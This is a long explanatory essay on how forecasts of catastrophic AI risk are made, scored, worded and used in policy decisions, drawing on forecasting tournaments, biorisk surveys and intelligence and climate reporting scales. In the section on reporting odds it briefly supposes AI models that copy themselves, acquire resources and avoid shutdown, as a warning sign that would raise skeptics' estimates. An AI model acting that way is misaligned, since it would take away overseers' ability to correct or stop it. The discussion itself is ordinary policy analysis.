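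They did better at predicting the effect of an intervention in a simulated epidemic. When told that a quarter, half or 90 percent of the population would receive a vaccine, all 23 models in this comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of equations for the spread of disease. These equations used only information in the report, so the models could have made better forecasts with what they had. No one has such equations for how a society responds to transformative AI.

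It is also hard to separate a policy's effects from the reasons for adopting it. Suppose a forecaster says an AI disaster is more likely if Congress passes a strict safety law. That could be because the law would do harm, or because Congress would be more likely to pass it after alarming accidents, which would be signs of danger. Alexander suggests AI systems could deal with this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which would be tedious for people. At least one company tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The researchers he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions in general.

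AI forecasters have no record on distant questions. ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it enters, and the 297 questions in Metaculus's spring contest all resolved between January and May 2026. Someone who asks one of today's best systems for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is relying on skill it has shown over a few months. Even its ten-year forecasts will not resolve until 2036.

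## How can a forecast be judged before its outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until it is too late to use it. Researchers have therefore tried to judge such forecasts against things they can observe now, such as other people's forecasts or the same forecaster's answers to related questions.

### Paying people to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing the missing outcome with the judgment of other skilled forecasters. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The 2022 tournament rewarded long-run forecasts in a similar way.

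Reciprocal scoring resembles a newspaper contest that Keynes described, in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. Keynes used it to explain why share prices can diverge from what companies are worth, since contestants have no reason to pick the faces they find prettiest. People therefore need some reason to aim at the truth under reciprocal scoring.

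Karger and colleagues give the example of a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

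In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, about subjects such as Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on how close their answers were to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On a scale where zero is the lottery group's average error and lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The panel-matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave.

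This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. That gave them a reason to be accurate, and a panel forecasting 2100 can't be rewarded in the same way. The people paid to match the panel also don't seem to have been especially good at it, since their median answer was further from the panel's than the accuracy group's was on seven of the ten questions. Most of them probably gave their own best guess, as the method is meant to encourage, but this doesn't show what people do when they know the consensus and disagree with it.

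### What if the consensus is wrong?

Someone who believes the risk of a catastrophe is 20 percent, but expects the other group's median to be 2 percent, will earn the most by answering 2. Karger and colleagues' model softens this by assuming that forecasters also care about the truth. If x is what a person believes, m is what they expect the others to say, and α and π are the weights they put on truth and on the prize, their best answer is

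(αx + πm) ÷ (α + π).

If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, this person should say (20 + 3 × 2)/4 = 6.5 percent, which is neither what they believe nor what they expect others to say. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone gets an independent and unbiased clue about the truth, so a person's best guess about the others' average equals their own belief. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration plainly didn't make that assumption about each other.

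Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has found an obscure article and is tempted to ignore it because the other team won't have seen it. They recommend large teams because, if each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that they all miss it. Large teams help with facts that people accept once they find them, but they don't help a forecaster whose argument the other team has read and rejected, as often happens in the debate about AI.

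A second study shows that agreement between skilled groups doesn't guarantee accuracy. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen successful forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid and how 13 policies would change them. The researchers asked them to assume that each policy took effect at once and that nothing else changed, so that they wouldn't confuse a policy's effects with the reasons a government might adopt it. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at 15 percent.

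Some researchers also treat skill at predicting other people's forecasts as a sign of good judgment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend testing this skill alongside ordinary accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives it as one reason to trust superforecasters' odds of catastrophe over experts' higher ones, because people who gave lower odds were better at predicting others' forecasts. This seems like weak evidence, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a common view will predict the group fairly well even if that view is wrong.

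### A question for the panel of 2030

A panel can also settle a vague question by voting on it later. In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked them what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

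titotal, following up a point that another reader had noticed, explained why these are different quantities. Suppose that 90 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and 20 percent would choose it otherwise. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely should then answer

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 percent.

On the same assumptions, someone who answered 23 percent would think rapid progress only about 4 percent likely. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored answers by squared error, which makes 36 percent the best answer here. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20 percent, the likelier of the two results.

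The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report to state that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't show what the experts believed. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others may have misread it without noticing.

There was a good reason for the odd wording. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes. Ezra Karger also argued that if a stubborn panelist is sure to choose "rapid" whatever happens, it is more useful to ask him what his colleagues will say. titotal suggested asking for both the probability of rapid progress and the expected vote. That seems the better design, since readers mainly want to know the probability and the institute could still score the vote. (titotal didn't think that the mistake undermined the report's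 other findings.)

### Choosing nearer questions

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that should change a long-run estimate. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that person's estimate a lot. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then asked superforecasters and experts how likely the most promising events were and how likely extinction would be if each one happened.

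A person's answers to such questions must fit together. If U is the long-run outcome and C is the nearer event, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 10 percent. They think a certain warning sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing, and would raise their estimate to 25 percent if it did. If it doesn't appear, their estimate must fall to

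(0.10 − 0.20 × 0.25) ÷ 0.80 = 6.25 percent.

This calculation relies on a rule called "conservation of expected evidence", which also limited how far the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration could expect to move. Under this rule, people can't consistently treat every result as bad news. Someone who would worry more if an AI system failed a safety test can't also worry more if it passed, on the grounds that it must be hiding something. If both results would raise their estimate of the risk, their current estimate is too low.

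McCaslin and colleagues measure how informative a question is by how much its answer should improve a person's logarithmic score on the long-run question. When an estimate moves from p to q, the expected gain is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the example, this is 0.092 if the warning sign appears and 0.009 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is about 0.026. Learning for certain whether the disaster will happen would be worth 0.325, so checking for the warning sign is worth about 8 percent as much.

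None of the real questions scored that high with the superforecasters. The best, at 6.3 percent, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response. The best with a 2030 deadline, at 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems in some country would shut many people out of things like their savings, elections or the internet. None of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites scored above 0.3 percent. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions are a fairly weak benchmark, because people don't choose them for what the answers would reveal about extinction.

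The scores come from only eight superforecasters, whose opinions varied widely. One person's strong view helped put the question about savings and elections near the top, and for every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. The scores depend on people's predictions of how they would react, as in the adversarial collaboration. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative questions, in a series that closes in July 2100.

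### A warning sign that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on biological risk gives some indication of what happens when such a condition is met. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that chance. The later figures in the table come from a separate survey, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

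| Who answered | Assumption | Median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts | None | 0.3% |
| 46 experts | AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| 46 experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 46 experts | The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |
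| 77 forecasters, later | None | 0.3% |
| 65 of the 77, after a laboratory trial | None | 0.2% |

Most participants in the first survey thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. Within months, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The following winter, the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed human experts on the same test.

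If the experts had predicted their own reactions correctly, their median should have risen to about 1.5 percent. The institute doesn't appear to have published a second survey of the same 46 people. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median among 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists was 0.3 percent after o3 had met the condition. The original experts had given the same median with no assumption about AI.

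The two surveys asked different people, and some in the second may not have heard about o3's result. A conditional forecast also covers whatever usually comes with the condition. For most experts in the first survey, AI that matched virologists by early 2026 would have meant much faster progress than they expected, so they may have imagined a system that could also greatly help an amateur in a laboratory, which o3 couldn't necessarily do.

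A laboratory trial gives this explanation some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 novices with access to AI completed three core tasks involved in producing a virus, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. There were too few successes to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. The much stronger models of late 2026 might also do better.

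After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. It is a little surprising that so many made no change, since the result was far from what most of them had expected. Some may have already thought that an attacker was unlikely to be a novice.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Before an outcome is known, researchers can check whether people's answers to related questions conflict. In Parry and colleagues' study, forecasters who expected about 27 percent of the AI group to succeed put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3 percent. But when they imagined a future trial in which 25 percent succeeded, the median risk was 0.7 percent. A result close to what they had expected shouldn't have more than doubled their estimate. Some of the increase is reasonable, because AI made people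 five times as likely to succeed in the imagined trial and only about twice as likely in the original forecasts. Medians can also conflict even when each person's answers are consistent.

One person's answers are easier to check. McCaslin and colleagues' survey automatically tested whether each forecast of extinction was at least as high as the probability of a warning sign multiplied by the probability of extinction if that sign appeared. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1 percent chance, a warning sign a 10 percent chance, and extinction a 20 percent chance if the sign appears. The last two numbers imply at least a 2 percent chance of extinction, so at least one of the three is wrong. The survey asked people with such answers to revise them, but the check can't identify which number to change. A person in a hurry may change whichever is easiest and end up with answers that are consistent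 but no closer to what they believe.

These checks also cannot settle the dispute between the two camps. Someone who would move from 0.1 percent to 0.25 or 0.0625 percent is exactly as coherent as the forecaster who would move from 10 percent to 25 or 6.25 percent.

Checking a series of forecasts over time is more demanding, because people can't go back and adjust old answers. A coherent forecaster can't predict the direction of their next change of mind, so if their first estimate is p, the squares of all their later changes should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p). For someone who starts at 10 percent, the limit is 0.09. Going up to 30 percent and back to 10 gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, almost all the movement they should expect before the question resolves. Unusual news could justify one such swing, but a person whose p(doom) swings this much every year is overreacting. Steady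 movement in one direction is also suspicious, because someone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried already.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their participants as questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates by as much as they predicted. Someone who expected to raise their estimate from 10 to 25 percent but raises it only to 11 may have misjudged how they would react, or other news may have reassured them in the meantime. The researchers would have to ask participants which explanation applies.

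## How should such odds be reported and used?

A careful forecast is of little use to people who misread it. Words such as "unlikely" can hide large disagreements, as American intelligence officers discovered in 1951. Forecasters often prefer such words anyway, because a percentage can make a forecast seem more precise than it is.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 percent, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their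 answers ran from 20 to 80 percent.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned percentages to five expressions, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). They wanted to reserve "possible" for events that were important enough to plan for but whose odds couldn't be estimated from the evidence. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

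### What readers make of "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also defines its likelihood terms numerically. American intelligence agencies now have a similar scale, which ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies.)

| Climate panel | American intelligence |
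|---|---|
| Virtually certain: over 99% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| Very likely: over 90% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Likely: over 66% | Likely: 55–80% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Unlikely: under 33% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
| Very unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

Publishing such a table doesn't ensure that readers follow it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and give the lowest and highest probabilities its authors might have meant. About half the people who read "very unlikely" without the definitions gave a range entirely above 10 percent, as did about half of those who could open the table of definitions at any time.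 One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a second negative, which may have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numbers appeared beside the words each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and Budescu recommends always doing this. He also suggests redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. British and Australian readers' estimates matched those new definitions only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the panel's own.

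One of the panel's authors saw no need to change the existing terms. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, he said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood, because people who misread a word usually don't know it. Kent learned of the confusion over Yugoslavia only because an official happened to ask.

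Words are especially unsuitable for the odds of an AI catastrophe, because most of the disputed probabilities are very low. The climate panel would describe both the skeptics' 0.12 percent and a risk of one in a million as "exceptionally unlikely". The American scale has no term for either, since it stops at 1 percent. A forecaster should therefore give a number, preferably in two forms, such as "0.12 percent, or about 1 in 830". Both forms are useful because people can answer very differently when a question asks for "1 in X" instead of a percentage.

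### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may worry that they will lose public trust if they admit how uncertain a figure is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some participants read only a figure, such as a fall of 116,000 in British unemployment. Others also saw a range, such as 17,000 to 215,000, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

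Across the experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range barely affected trust in the people who produced the number, and the sentence reduced it slightly. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent beside the headline figure of 3.9 percent had no measurable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment with 10,519 people, which also found that a range might slightly reduce trust in a number but didn't affect trust in its source.

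These results are encouraging, but they concern statistics about the present. Readers may react differently to a forecast for 2100, especially when the estimates differ more than a hundredfold. In one of the experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was. Readers who see "0.12 to 20 percent" may likewise fail to notice how large the disagreement is, unless the forecaster explains it. If they then trust a poorly supported number less, that is reasonable.

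### Likelihood and confidence

A range of probabilities doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is, so the climate panel reports confidence on a second scale, separate from likelihood. Since 2010, the panel has rated confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made it hard to distinguish from a likelihood.

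The American standard asks analysts to explain both their confidence level and the likelihood of an event, but forbids them to put the two in the same sentence. If an analyst writes, "We have low confidence that an attack is likely," a reader could easily conclude that an attack is unlikely. A clearer version is, "An attack is likely (55 to 80 percent). Our confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on one source." The climate panel often puts both in one sentence, so its readers have to be more careful.

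Under the American standard, analysts are also supposed to explain what causes their uncertainty, name developments that would change their judgment, and note any change from earlier reports. These are good rules for AI forecasts too, but analysts don't seem to follow the standard consistently. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, the standard never defined the confidence levels, so agencies have used them in different ways. In The Cipher Brief, a practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that very few used the likelihood scale. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that publishing a scale doesn't ensure that analysts use it.

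### How the main AI reports describe the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may adopt bad policies if they act early but may act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Its summary and section on AI capabilities by 2030 use words such as "likely" and "plausible" without a numerical scale. The summary's prediction that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", for example, could mean a probability of 60 percent or 95 percent.

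The report presents four OECD scenarios for the period up to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows down, continues at its present pace or accelerates. The report calls all four plausible and gives no odds, which is close to how Kent wanted people to use "possible". However, readers may assume each scenario has a 25 percent chance, since people given a list of outcomes seem to start by dividing the probability equally.

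The report does quote other people's odds on a narrower question, whether AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median forecast was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says expert opinion varies widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. That description could mean a range of 5 to 15 percent or one of 0.1 to 25 percent.

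The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People who put the risk at anything from one in a million to 90 percent could agree with that sentence. The panel's 40 members, who come from different countries, would probably struggle to agree on a number, but they could publish the range of their individual estimates.

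### "There is a 25 percent chance of doom"

This sentence doesn't specify what would happen, by when or under what conditions, or who made the estimate. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 provides enough information for a fuller version:

In spring 2023, 11 people chosen for their concern about AI gave a median probability of 25 percent (1 in 4) that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. Their forecasts did not assume any particular speed of AI progress or any new laws. Eleven skeptics gave a median of 0.1 percent (1 in 1,000). Confidence in both figures is low because they are based on arguments and historical parallels, with no similar events to count and no forecaster with a record of predicting them. The median concerned participant expected to lower their forecast to 2 percent if most careful thinkers accepted a theoretical solution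 to the problem of making AI pursue its designers' goals. The median skeptic expected to raise theirs to 1 percent if testers found by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The middle paragraph could also include answers to the two extra questions Lohn recommends, about how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. A statement about a policy should give the probability with the policy and without it.

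This version is too long for a headline. A one-sentence version should give the event, the deadline and both groups' estimates: "People worried about AI put the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster by 2100 at 25 percent, while skeptics put it at 0.1 percent." An update should also mention that the groups' medians were 20 and 0.12 percent by the end of the project.

### When is a measure worth its cost?

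A policymaker who has these two figures still has to decide what to do. Suppose a disaster would cost L and has probability p, and a measure that costs C would remove a share s of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss, including the cost of the measure, is C + (1 − s)pL. The measure is worth adopting if this second figure is lower, which means that

p > C ÷ (sL).

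Suppose the disaster would cost 100 and the measure would halve the risk. If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking when the probability of disaster is above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. If it costs 0.01, the threshold is 0.02 percent.

| Cost of the measure | Risk needed to justify it | At the skeptics' 0.12% | At the concerned camp's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Reject | Adopt |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | Adopt | Adopt |

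Halving the risk would lower it by 0.06 percentage points on the skeptics' figure and by 10 points on the concerned camp's. Both camps should therefore support a measure that halves the risk if it costs less than a 0.06-point reduction is worth, and oppose it if it costs more than a 10-point reduction is worth. A policymaker needs to decide which camp is right only for measures whose cost falls between those two values.

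Whether a measure is worth adopting depends as much on how well it works as on the size of the risk. If the cheap measure would remove only 1 percent of the risk instead of half, its threshold rises from 0.02 percent to 1 percent, and the camps again disagree about whether to adopt it. The measure that costs 1 would then not be worth adopting even if disaster were certain. Sarma and colleagues observe that a policymaker who hears of a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular action would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies.

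The estimate of the loss matters just as much. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent may put L at 100,000 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold for the measure that costs 1 from 2 percent to 0.002 percent. With a large enough loss, the rule can justify almost any precaution that has some chance of working. C should also include any harm the precaution does, such as delaying a medical treatment or concentrating power in a few companies, though such harm may be hard to measure. The rule also assumes that only the average result matters, so a government that wants to avoid the worst outcomes would act at a lower probability.

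### Choosing without agreed odds

Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes described in their 2003 book on long-term policy, is an alternative for people who can't agree on probabilities. Analysts start with several possible policies and simulate how each would perform in hundreds or thousands of different futures. They look for futures in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again. They often add a rule for tightening or relaxing the policy as evidence arrives. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

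One way to compare policies across futures is by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available one would have been. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this table, the first number in each cell is the total cost, including any damage from a disaster, and the number in brackets is the regret.

| Policy | AI is safe | Disaster that would cost 100 | Disaster that would cost 1,000 |
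|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 100 (50) | 1,000 (860) |
| Moderate: costs 10, prevents half the damage | 10 (10) | 60 (10) | 510 (370) |
| Strict: costs 40, prevents 90% of the damage | 40 (40) | 50 (0) | 140 (0) |

If we consider only the first two futures, the largest regret is 50 for doing nothing, 10 for the moderate policy and 40 for the strict one, so the minimax regret rule leads to the moderate policy without anyone having to give a probability. But a person who wanted the lowest expected cost would choose that policy only if they thought the risk of disaster was between 20 and 75 percent. Minimax regret therefore leads to the same choice as believing that the risk is at least as high as the concerned camp's median, and the skeptics would probably not regard that as neutral.

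Adding the third future changes the largest regrets to 860, 370 and 40, so the choice shifts to the strict policy, even if the larger disaster has only a one in a billion chance. Leaving out such a far-fetched future would avoid this, but requires a judgment about how likely it is. People who can't agree on the odds of a disaster may not agree on whether to include it.

Adding a policy can also change which one the rule selects, even if it doesn't select the new one. In the first two futures, for example, banning advanced AI might also be an option. The loss from a ban is 60 if AI is safe, because people miss out on its benefits, but only 5 if AI would have caused a disaster. The largest regrets are now 95 for doing nothing, 55 for the moderate policy, 45 for the strict one and 60 for the ban. The rule now selects the strict policy instead of the moderate one, although the losses from both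 are the same as before.

Robust decision making is less vulnerable to a single extreme case because analysts test a policy across many futures. But a policy that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures has a 90 percent chance of success only if those futures are equally likely, and the analysts chose which ones to simulate. The method partly addresses this by leaving probabilities until the end. Once analysts know where a policy fails, they can ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another policy to be better. This is the threshold rule again, and people may find it easier to say whether a risk is above 2 percent than to agree on its exact probability.

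### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, in a report published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026. AI models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers advise governments to use forecasts to choose and organise scenarios, rather than to find the best policy for one predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, and the researchers want governments to prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way.

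One recommendation is to start with investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and ways to track trends. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. The case for strict safety requirements in the near term depends on powerful AI arriving soon, while the case for waiting to see how AI affects jobs depends on having time to respond. Governments should state the timelines they are assuming and review them as evidence arrives.

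The evidence to wait for before acting depends on the policy area. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to set up the programs. For security, they also advise planning for the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building testing capacity too early. This advice applies the threshold rule with a small C and a large L.

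Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI models would go from completing week-long tasks to two-week tasks by around March 2027. A useful trigger needs to specify the test and the success rate, because people could otherwise dispute whether a test task counts as a project, or whether succeeding half the time is enough.

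Sarma and colleagues think that reaching a trigger should lead to a review, not automatically to a particular policy. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single one of these events caused a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues conclude that it is hard to choose thresholds and responses in advance. This is a sensible warning, but the same history shows how easily governments can ignore a trigger that commits them to nothing. Governments could at least commit to holding the review by a fixed date and publishing their reasons if they decide not to act.

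### If nobody gives a probability

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of extinction risk shouldn't guide policy, governments need more than scenarios, because they can't fully prepare for every one. Calling AI disasters, pandemics and wars all "plausible" doesn't help a government divide a budget among them. Kent made the same point with a race between ten horses, one of which has three legs. Any of them could win, but nobody should bet on them all equally.

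Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder to notice when experts change their minds. If the median estimate of a risk rose from 2 to 10 percent, a report that called the risk "plausible" both times would hide the change. Readers also can't score such a report later. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 cover almost every way AI could progress, so calling them all plausible will look correct whichever one happens. Forecasters who had given each scenario a probability could compare their accuracy in 2030.
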